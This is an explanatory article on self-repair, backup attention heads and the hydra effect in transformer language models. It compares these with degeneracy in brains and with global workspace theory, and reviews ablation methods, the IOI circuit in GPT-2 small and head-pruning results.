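# Backup attention heads, self-repair and the hydra effect compared with degeneracy in brains

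## Attention heads, ablation, degeneracy and specialist processors

In language model research, self-repair is the tendency of a model's later components to partly compensate when a researcher switches off an earlier one. The earlier component is often an attention head, a small unit that copies information from earlier words to the current word. Backup behaviour is a narrower term for particular heads contributing much more once others are switched off. The hydra effect, named after the mythical monster that regrew its heads, is a narrower term for a later attention layer contributing more when an entire earlier one is off. Something similar seems to happen in brains, where a person may keep an ability after damage to the tissue that normally supports it. Neuroscientists often explain this by degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function.

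Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, often describe an attention head by one job, such as copying a name. They disagree about whether that description is still accurate if another head can do the same job. The answer is also relevant to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness which assumes that a mind has specialised parts.

### How a transformer layer works

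Almost all modern language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. The transformer computes these logits through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, plus a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward block that runs after the heads or in parallel with them.

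Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this machinery in the way that work on self-repair has since adopted. Each token position has a residual stream, a long vector that serves as a running sum. It begins as the vector that stands for the token itself. Every head and every MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so that after layer l the stream is

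zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the combined output of the layer's heads and mₗ the output of its MLP. Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers have no other route to one another. Whatever a component writes stays in the sum for every later layer to read, unless a later component cancels it by writing the negative. The stream is also wide. It can have tens of thousands of dimensions in a large model, while one head often works with 64 or 128, so two heads can write in separate directions and never interact. They can also write in the same direction, and then their contributions add up.

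Only components that run after a head can compensate for its removal. All the heads in a layer read the same version of the residual stream, and none receives another's output before the next layer, so removing one does not affect the others in that layer. In the standard design, the MLP in the same layer runs after the heads and can therefore respond to the change. In some models, such as the Pythia family, the MLP runs in parallel with the heads, so the change affects only later layers.

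A head consists of two separable operations. The query-key part determines where the head attends. The current position produces a query vector, and that position and every earlier one produce a key vector. The dot product of query and key sets how much weight each position gets, and a function called softmax makes the weights sum to one. The output-value part determines what the head writes. Each position also produces a value vector, the head averages these according to the weights, and an output matrix converts the average into a vector that fits the residual stream. With A for the weights, V and O for the value and output matrices, and xⱼ for the stream at position j, the head adds

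O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

to the stream at position i.

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes that anyone can plot a head's attention pattern and see which tokens the head attends to, whereas the value vector is a dense list of numbers, none of which need correspond to anything with a name. A description of a head's job, such as "copies names", is therefore partly observed and partly inferred.

A head in a later layer can depend on the output of a head in an earlier one. Suppose a text has mentioned Marie Curie and now reaches "Marie" again, and each name is one token. In an early layer, one head attends from every token to the token before it, leaving a trace of "Marie" in the stream at "Curie". In a later layer, another head has a query at the new "Marie" that matches this trace, so it attends to "Curie" and copies it, making "Curie" more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call the later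 head an induction head. They found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as one would expect if an induction head needs the output of an earlier head.

An MLP transforms the information already in the residual stream at a single position, without moving any between positions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes MLPs as enriching that information with new concepts. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLPs than attention heads, and mostly studied small models without MLPs.

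### Ablation

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with something else while the model processes a text, then observing how the answer changes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out the parallel with standard methods in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong without it. Networks are in some ways much easier to experiment on than brains, because experimenters know every connection, can read every internal value, and can undo the damage and try again. The model's weights also don't change between the ablation and the output, so any compensation happens within a single pass through the layers rather than through learning or healing.

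The simplest replacement for a head's output is a vector of zeros. Zero ablation is easy to carry out, but a head seldom outputs zeros in ordinary use, so the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. A drop in performance may be due more to the unusual input than to the loss of the head. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many texts. This keeps what the head contributes regardless of the text and removes what was specific to the current text. However, the average may not resemble any output the head produces.

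Resample ablation avoids that problem. The researcher runs the model on a different text, stores the head's output there, and inserts it into the original run. McGrath and colleagues consider this probably the most principled method, because every inserted vector occurs naturally. A single borrowed output may happen to help or harm the answer, which makes the measurement noisy, so they averaged the effects of outputs borrowed from 15 alternative prompts. Averaging the effects differs from inserting one average output, because later layers do not respond in proportion to their input.

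With resampling, the text that the replacement comes from also determines what the ablation removes. Using an unrelated passage removes everything the head was carrying, while using the same sentence with different names removes the original names but can keep information about the sentence's form.

### Direct effect, total effect and the self-repair formula

Self-repair is a gap between two measures of how much a component matters.

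A component's direct effect on a token is what it adds to the token's output score, or logit, with everything else fixed. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size, then multiplies it by a matrix that holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The stream is a sum of component outputs, so if we hold the divisor fixed, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component (plus a constant). Each term is that component's direct effect, and it equals the dot product of the component's normalised output with the token's direction.

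In the Curie example, the later head has a large direct effect on the logit of "Curie". The trace left by the earlier head has no direct effect, because it sits at a different position, and only the stream at the position where the model makes its prediction feeds into the logits. The earlier head has an indirect effect, which passes entirely through the later head.

The total effect is how the output changes when a researcher alters a component and allows everything after it to respond. McGrath and colleagues define both measures in the notation of causal inference, where do(Z = z′) means forcing the variable Z to take the value z′. With Y for the logit and M for all the other variables in the network,

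total effect = Y(do Z = z′) − Y

change in direct effect = Y(do Z = z′, M = its original value) − Y

An ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect. To measure its direct effect, experimenters hold the rest of the network at its values from the intact run, or calculate the head's term in the sum. Many experiments measure the logit difference instead of a single logit. This is the logit of the right answer minus that of a competing one, such as "Mary" minus "John" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference.

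One would expect an ablation to cost at least as much as the component's direct effect. The component's own contribution disappears, and later components that relied on it may fail as well. Self-repair is the reverse case, in which the ablation costs less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Take a head whose direct effect is 0.5. A resample ablation brings this close to zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing downstream responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. Suppose that it falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes elsewhere have made good three fifths of the loss.

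The formula can give other results for the same head. If the logit fell by 0.7, the self-repair would be −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage because later components have become worse at the task. If the logit rose by 0.1, the self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head contributed, and the model would do better without it. The signs flip for a head with a negative direct effect, which lowers the correct token's logit. Removing such a head should raise the logit, and if later components offset part of the rise, the self-repair is negative.

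Since the formula works by subtraction, it cannot identify the source of the repair. Another head may contribute more, a component that opposed the ablated head may now oppose less, or the divisor in the final normalisation can change. McGrath and colleagues illustrate part of the problem with a toy network whose output is y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x normally equals u. They ask which functions f would leave the output unchanged when x is set to zero. One is f = −x, which they call erasure. It always cancels x, so y is zero before and after the ablation. Another is an f that equals zero when x = u and equals u otherwise, so y stays at u because f supplies the missing amount. The total effect of removing x is zero in both networks, but only in the second does f replace x's contribution.

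### Degeneracy, redundancy and pluripotentiality

Biologists define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, takes this definition from Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally. Edelman had earlier worked with Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns on a mathematical measure of degeneracy. The classic example is the genetic code, which has 64 possible codons, or three-letter sequences, for only 20 amino acids. The amino acid serine has six codons. Four of them (UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG) differ only in the last letter, so a mutation there does no harm, as *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* points out.

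Codons are a limited example of degeneracy because each has a single meaning. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) uses the term for components with several partly overlapping functions, which make them interchangeable under some conditions but not others. For instance, cells can process glucose through glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway. Each can substitute for the other if necessary, although their overall effects on the cell are not identical. This sense is closer to what people mean when they compare attention heads with brain regions.

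Redundancy means that identical copies perform the same function. Whitacre's example is the heart's pacemaker cells, which all generate the same beat. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues, 2010) compares a boat with two engines, which is redundant, to a boat with sails and oars, which is degenerate. An empty fuel tank stops both engines, but oars still work when the wind drops. Some neuroscientists use "redundancy" differently. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses it to mean inefficiency. In that sense, being able to lift a cup with either hand is degeneracy, and using both hands when one would do is redundancy.

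Attention heads in one model typically share the same architecture but differ in their weights, so it is unclear whether they count as "structurally different". Usage in neuroscience suggests that they do. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, illustrates degeneracy with two simulated versions of a small crustacean circuit. Both contain the same types of neuron and produce nearly the same rhythm, but the strengths of their ion channels and synapses are very different. Figdor is more cautious. On Figdor's reading, Edelman and Gally count a single difference in connectivity as a different structure, which may be too generous for philosophers who want to know whether different structures can realise one mental function. A stricter rule would count only whole anatomical areas and networks.

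Pluripotentiality is the converse of degeneracy: one structure serves more than one function. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, got its name from a nineteenth-century hypothesis about speech production, but Figdor lists evidence that it also plays a role in grammar, musical syntax, the perception of rhythmic motion and visual search. A system can have either property without the other. For example, two structures might share one function and do nothing else. But if a structure that normally serves one function takes over a different function from a damaged structure, it must be pluripotential, because it can serve both. Figdor adds that degenerate systems need not all be active at the same time, since one may stay latent until another stops working.

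### Global workspace theory and the idea of a specialist

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in the 1980s, holds that a mind contains many specialist processors that run in parallel and mostly without consciousness. One might recognise faces, another parse speech, and another plan a reach of the hand. Their results compete to enter a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts whatever wins to all the processors at once. According to the theory, a content is conscious when the workspace broadcasts it. The theory assumes that specialists both supply the contents and receive them. If every part of the system had the same abilities and information, a broadcast would give no part anything it lacked. Finding out whether a language model has such an architecture therefore requires finding specialists in it, and attention heads are an obvious place to look.

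A specialist may not have to be the only part that can do its job. Figdor distinguishes functional specialisation from localizationism, the research programme that maps particular cognitive functions to particular brain areas. Specialisation by itself allows several areas to serve the same function and one area to serve several. Localizationists often also assume that a region has only one task and is the only region responsible for it. The opposite extreme is equipotentiality, the psychologist Karl Lashley's theory that any region of cortex can in principle serve any function, which would leave no specialists. Attention heads could fall anywhere between these extremes, so it is unclear whether either of two heads is a specialist if one can take over the other's job.

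## What happens when heads are removed

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first backup heads while studying how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs one simple task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they had already identified the heads that seemed to produce the answer, and they discovered the backups when they removed all of these heads to check whether any others did the same thing. Much of the later work on backup heads uses the same model and task.

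In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the repeated name by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of cases.

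### The IOI circuit

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. They used a method they call path patching, which replaces what a head sends along one route with what it would send for a sentence with different names, and leaves the other routes unchanged. If the logit difference changes, the route matters. They first looked for the heads that act on the output, then for the heads that act on those, and so on back towards the start of the model.

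The circuit begins at the second "John", where two kinds of head detect the repeat. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record where the first one was. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads in early layers, which copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". The induction heads at the second "John" match this information and attend to "went". In the Marie Curie example, an induction head used such a match to predict the next word, but in the IOI circuit its output marks that "John" has occurred before, and where.

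Four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, here John) then carry this marker to the last word, "to". They attend mostly to the second "John", and their output changes the queries of the heads in the final step so that those heads avoid "John". The marker has two parts, one for the name itself and one for the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences, and the resulting logit difference was approximately

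2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 if intact and −1 if reversed. The name signal counts as 0 if it concerns an unrelated name. The position of the first "John" matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, GPT-2 small preferred "John" by 3.16 logits.

In the last step, three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the answer. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. At "to", these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed many names through only the output-value part of each head. The same name came out among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

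Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the name movers by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads are hedging, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes in training.

### The discovery of backup heads

Most steps in the circuit involve several similar heads, so there could have been more name movers than the three that path patching had found. To check, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This kept the information about grammar and removed the information about the names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, even though these three heads had made the largest positive direct contributions to the answer.

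Path patching in the damaged model showed that some heads that had previously helped only slightly were now the main contributors. The negative heads subtracted less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now added. Wang and colleagues called eight of the positive contributors backup name mover heads. Each had to belong to no other group in the circuit and have an effect above 2% after the knockout. The researchers describe this choice of eight heads as arbitrary.

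They then looked at how the eight had behaved before the knockout, and found that they differed from one another:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resembled name movers.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both.
- Head 11.2 favoured the first "John" and copied it.
- Head 9.7 attended to the second "John". The main text describes it as tracking and copying the subjects of clauses, while the appendix describes it as writing negatively.

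Only half of the backups looked like spare name movers beforehand. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the removed heads and come before the third, so the knockout cannot have changed their outputs. It could only change the effect of those outputs, through later MLPs or the final normalisation. The other six backups come late enough to respond to at least some of the missing heads.

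The 26 heads do not fully explain the model's behaviour either. When Wang and colleagues kept only these heads and ablated the rest, the model retained 87% of its logit difference. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the full model and the isolated circuit differently, the two differed by 3.09 logits in the worst case. Other parts of the model evidently matter once enough of the circuit has been removed. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would favour perfectly redundant parts. They think heads are more likely to look redundant when researchers study only a narrow range of the model's behaviour. If so, two heads with the same role in IOI sentences would be an example of degeneracy.

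Later experiments have reproduced the main result in GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three name movers while developing a method for finding backups. The logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, and the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The starting logit difference was lower than the earlier 3.56, but the pattern was the same. *ObserverBench* (2026) reports the known backup behaviour under mean ablation, and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports it under both mean and zero ablation, so the behaviour doesn't depend on one choice of replacement value.

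*Mechanistic Tomography* also helps explain why the loss is so small. Mean ablation of the two negative heads alone raised the logit difference by 2.27, but ablating the name movers as well raised it by only 0.14. Removing the name movers therefore lowered the logit difference by about 2.1 when the negative heads were already gone, compared with the 0.28 that Gong and colleagues measured with the negative heads in place. The backups are thus only part of the reason the loss is small, and the weakening of the negative heads seems to be another large part.

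### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues did not know whether such compensation occurred outside their special case, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a different model on a different task. They used a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and prompted it with 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). They ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads.

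To find out which later layers respond when an attention layer is ablated, they first ran a prompt through the intact model and calculated the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP on the token that the model ranked highest. Then they ablated one attention layer by resampling and recalculated all the direct effects. Layers before the ablated one cannot change, and the ablated layer's own effect should drop to about zero. Any difference in a later layer is a response to the ablation.

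In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLPs also compensated for the loss. In the intact model, these MLPs partly erase what the attention layers have added, pushing down the leading answer. With layer 18 ablated, they had less to erase and pushed that answer down less.

To measure the whole response, they summed these changes. If layer k is the ablated attention layer, the compensatory effect is

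CE = Σ ΔDE(aₗ) over l > k + Σ ΔDE(mₗ) over l ≥ k

where ΔDE is the change in a layer's direct effect, and aₗ and mₗ are the attention and MLP outputs, as before. The second sum starts at layer k itself because, in this model, the MLP runs after the attention heads. For each layer they then plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect that the ablation had removed, with one point for each prompt, and fitted a straight line.

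The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance, so the layer's contribution on a given prompt predicted the size of the response quite accurately. The quality of the fit measures how regular the compensation was. The amount restored depends instead on the slope of the line, which was below one at every layer past 13, so compensation was incomplete. In the middle layers, about 70% of the lost logit returned.

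Both figures combine the two kinds of response, in proportions that vary with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, later attention layers contributed much more to the response. By layer 22, the MLPs were the better predictor of the total response, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs erasing less. The well-known 92% mostly reflects MLPs erasing less when there is less to erase, so it is weak evidence for the image behind the name "hydra effect", in which new heads grow to replace the old.

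Compensation was also limited to part of the model. Ablating the earliest layers did great damage, although they had almost no direct effect on the output. They affect it through later layers, and nothing compensated for their loss. The very last layers had direct effects, but few layers came after them to compensate. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether a responding attention layer restored only the lost direct effect on the answer, or also the information that the ablated layer would have supplied to other components. They also did not study individual heads, so they left open whether the same heads compensate on different prompts.

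### Dropout as an explanation

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a common training method that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step so that the network cannot come to depend on any one of them. A model that has learned to work around missing values might also be able to work around missing heads.

DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout or stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole layers at random. The model still showed the hydra effect, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. Dropout could still strengthen backups in models trained with it. Testing this would require comparing two versions of a model that differ only in dropout, which McGrath and colleagues did not do.

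*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that as a model received further training on IOI sentences, self-repair of head 9.9, one of the three name movers, increased steadily until an abrupt shift in behaviour. The paper attributes this to dropout and a growing number of backup heads, but only as a hypothesis for future work.

Self-repair has no obvious benefit for a model trained without dropout. Heads do not fail in ordinary use, so parameters devoted to backups would seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues propose that the benefit may come during training. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, might occasionally break a component while improving something else, which they call "natural dropout". A model that could tolerate this would do better in training, even if the ability had no use afterwards. They stress that this is conjecture and did not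 test it. They also mention a rival explanation, superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have dimensions.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found something that resembles self-repair in models trained without damage. They trained small attention-only transformers on number sequences without errors, then corrupted some of the numbers in new sequences. The models could often still continue the sequences correctly. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input as a distinct problem from compensation for ablated parts, so this result provides little evidence about natural dropout. But it makes a network's ability to tolerate a kind of damage that was absent from its training less surprising.

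Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, iterative inference, in which each layer refines the model's prediction of the next token and later layers can do work that earlier ones didn't. If so, self-repair would be a side effect of how the model normally works, and could arise even if it had no benefit of its own.

### Single heads on ordinary text

IOI sentences and factual statements are narrow kinds of text, and McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers at a time. Rushing and Nanda therefore asked whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when a single head is removed. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn and measured self-repair on each of one million tokens from The Pile, the large and varied collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained.

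Removing a head often lowered performance, on average, by less than the head's direct effect would suggest. Rushing and Nanda found the same in other models, including two sizes of GPT-2, smaller Pythia models and Llama-7B. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they compared models using only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was greatest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens, though the amount varied widely even within a layer.

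On average the repair was partial, so removing a head still did some harm, but the amount of repair varied widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four selected heads in Pythia-410M. Even where a head showed clear self-repair on average, there was almost no repair on some tokens, while on others the compensation exceeded the loss and the model did better without the head. For two of the heads, including one with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the harm caused by removing the head.

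These results are much less orderly than the straight lines in the hydra study. Rushing and Nanda say their data rule out any simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads. They also warn against stating repair as a percentage of a head's direct effect, because that effect is often close to zero and dividing by it gives enormous values that dominate the average. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, because seven of the ten heads they could test in the IOI circuit responded in proportion to the amount of signal removed.

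Part of the disorder may come from the text. IOI sentences all pose the same problem, whereas a million tokens of web pages, books and code pose many different ones, and other heads may be able to back up a given head on some of them but not others. Rushing and Nanda also observed backup name movers copying names on general text, so heads that normally contribute little on IOI sentences can apparently copy names elsewhere.

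When repair is only partial, researchers can usually still find the most important heads by ablation, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and stand out even with some of their effect hidden. On a narrow task, however, compensation can be nearly complete, as it was for the three name movers.

### Induction heads and previous-token heads

Self-repair may not extend to every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda remark anecdotally, without giving measurements, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. They suggest that these heads do such basic work, on such a wide range of texts, that the model has dedicated parts for it.

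Their definition of self-repair could account for some of this. The previous-token head in the Marie Curie example had no direct effect on the prediction. For such a head, any harm from its removal counts as downstream breakage, even if other heads have prevented worse harm. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that studying only the repair of direct effects is a strong limitation.

Two later studies removed induction heads and measured the behaviour itself. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gave GPT-2 small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can predict the second block only by looking back at the first, so the improvement in its predictions from the first block to the second measures copying. Fixing the outputs of the five main induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of that improvement. Fixing 30 heads, including those five, removed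 94.7%, while fixing 30 random heads typically removed about 2%. Wang repeated the group ablation in six models, up to Pythia-2.8B, with similar results.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B on a task that required recognising a pattern from ten examples. Removing one induction head had very little effect on the model's ability to recognise the pattern, but removing more than three effectively disabled it.

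These results show that a model can lose an induction head and still copy, which is some evidence against the remark. But they do not show self-repair in the strict sense, because neither experiment compared the remaining heads' outputs before and after the removal. Those heads might have changed in response to the loss, or they might have kept doing what they did before.

Gong and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They removed sets of induction heads, duplicate token heads, S-inhibition heads or name movers, and then fixed each remaining head's output at its value in the intact model. If performance fell further, that head's response had been making up for part of the loss. They used these measurements to check their method of predicting which heads compensate. In 11 of 12 cases, covering all four kinds of head, the predicted and measured rankings agreed better than chance, but the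 average correlation was only 0.12. This suggests that some compensation occurs for induction heads too, but doesn't establish that the effect is large. Previous-token heads were not among the four kinds, so the original remark is still almost the only evidence about them.

### Self-repair in larger models

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and larger models may not behave the same way. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on IOI sentences. The Pythia models suit this comparison because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, Gupta and colleagues set to zero the heads that contributed most directly to the right name, which correspond roughly to the name movers in GPT-2 small.

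Ten heads may contribute much more to the answer in one model than in another, so enough heads were removed from each model to take away a similar direct contribution, about 0.8 logits. The amount to remove was set on one group of sentences, and the effects were measured on 2,000 new ones. In the table, a negative fall means that the logit difference rose, and the share restored is the part of the removed contribution that did not show up as a loss at the output.

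| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed (logits) | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models did slightly better after losing these heads. The three larger ones recovered less than half of the loss, and the two largest only about a third. The researchers saw the same trend in OPT, another family of models. It also appeared when they stored the heads' weights at low precision, which damaged the heads without removing them. In that experiment, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between.

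Much of the difference comes from heads that lower the right name's logit. In Pythia-410M, these heads subtract about 1.1 logits when the model is intact, and they can subtract much less when there is less to suppress. In Pythia-12B they subtract only about 0.2, so reducing the suppression can restore little. Gupta and colleagues think that smaller models favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers and then correct the excess, while the largest models need less correction. They tracked both quantities during training in four of the models, and the two broadly rose and fell together. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since they did not alter either quantity.

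The larger models still had backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the responding heads in Pythia-12B from compensating, by fixing their outputs at the intact model's values, the loss grew by 0.30 logits. Yet when the heads were free to respond, the total change across all the remaining attention heads was only 0.07 logits in the right name's favour. Some heads may have helped while others reduced the right name's advantage, but the researchers have not tested this. The helpful response was also spread across more heads, with 34 needed to account for at least 90% of it in Pythia-12B, compared with one in Pythia-1B.

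Differences in method may explain why these results appear to conflict with the hydra study, in which a model about the size of Pythia-6.9B recovered some 70% of a loss. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers, used factual prompts and measured the logit of the leading answer instead of a difference between two names. Gupta and colleagues tested only sentences built from IOI templates, so large models may compensate better on other tasks. Their largest model is also small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in a straight line beyond 12 billion parameters, because most of the drop occurred between 1.4 and 2.8 billion.

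## The view that compensation counts against heads as specialists

GPT-2 small kept 95% of its logit difference after losing all three name movers. One reading of this result is that some larger part of the model is responsible for copying the name, and most of the copying just happened to take place in those three heads. "Name mover" would then describe what a head was doing when researchers looked at it, rather than what kind of component it is. If most heads are like this, a language model may have no specialist processors, or its specialists may be something other than attention heads.

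Much of the evidence for this view comes from researchers who were asking other questions, such as how to make a model smaller.

### Dispensable heads

The simplest argument for this view is that if only one head performs a function, removing that head should remove the function. If the function survives, something larger than the head must be responsible for it, perhaps a group of heads or the whole network.

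Evidence of this kind is older than the research on self-repair and comes from pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) pruned an English-French translation model with 16 heads per layer. They also pruned BERT, a Google language model, which they used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They set the outputs of heads to zero without retraining either model. They scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

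The translation model's encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, has 96 heads. Only eight of them made a statistically significant difference when removed individually, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. Michel and colleagues then kept only the best head in a layer. Most layers did about as well with one head as with 16. A clear exception was the last layer through which the decoder, the part that writes the translation, attends to the encoder. Cutting that layer to one head lowered the BLEU score by more than 13.5 points out of 36. When they removed heads across the whole model, performance held up until about 20% of the translation model's heads were gone, or 40% of BERT's, and then fell sharply.

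Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed an even larger share. They gave each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-Russian translation model a gate that could switch it off, then continued training with a penalty for every gate left open. Switching off 38 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25.

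The two experiments tested different kinds of compensation. Michel and colleagues left the weights unchanged, so any compensation happened within a single pass through the model. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder, so the remaining heads could learn new functions. When few heads remained, some that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. This "drift" suggests that functions are not permanently tied to particular heads, but it is weak evidence that the heads could already perform the extra functions before the pruning.

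More recent results from models that generate text are at least as striking. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) searched for heads that GPT-2 XL did not need for predicting Wikipedia text, without changing any weights. Removing 729 of its 1,200 heads improved its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 374 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B also improved perplexity slightly. Some of the gain may reflect tuning to one kind of text, because they chose the heads using other passages from the same collection.

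If functions belong to groups of heads, removing the whole group should do much more damage than removing any one member. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found this pattern in small transformers (four layers of four heads) that had learned to sort numbers. Ye picked out heads that a common gradient-based method rates as important, although removing them one at a time does little harm. Removing one such head lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8, a difference Ye describes as fourteenfold. Removing several heads would do more damage than removing one even if they worked independently, so only part of the difference can be due to compensation. The joint loss also varied from 10 to 73 points between training runs. Still, Ye describes these heads as individually dispensable but collectively critical, which is close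 to what proponents of this view believe about heads in general.

### Why dispensable heads may still be specialists

A head may be dispensable because it does very little, in which case the fact that a model works without it isn't evidence that heads share functions. Because its attention weights must sum to one, a head that finds nothing relevant must still attend to something, and many heads put the surplus on the first token of the text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these "sink" heads explain much of the redundancy in language models. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) disputes that such heads are spare capacity. In the BLOOM family of models, it traces them to a fault in how the models represent distance between tokens, and reports that repairing the heads makes them useful again. Neither explanation requires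 another head to take over a lost function.

Other heads are dispensable only for the task that researchers measured. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also tested whether GPT-2 XL could recite passages from its training data. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the intact model reproduced the next 32 exactly for 5,540 passages. Pruning 729 "redundant" heads improved the model's predictions on Wikipedia text but reduced that number to 473. When the researchers selected heads using a different benchmark, they got a different set, and removing it also reduced recitation. They conclude that memorisation is spread across many heads. This supports the idea that some functions aren't confined to a single head, while weakening the idea that a head is idle or replaceable because the model can do well on one benchmark without it.

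The heads of a trained model are also not interchangeable. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 729 heads of GPT-2 XL at random, perplexity rose to 146.82.

Voita and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion from their own pruning to that of the dispensability argument. Before removing any heads, they had identified some with recognisable jobs. Some attended to the previous or next word, some followed grammatical relations, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Pruning removed these heads last. In the subtitle model, a version with only 17 encoder heads still had heads for every job. So the ease of pruning may mean that a few specialists provide most of what the heads contribute and the others add little.

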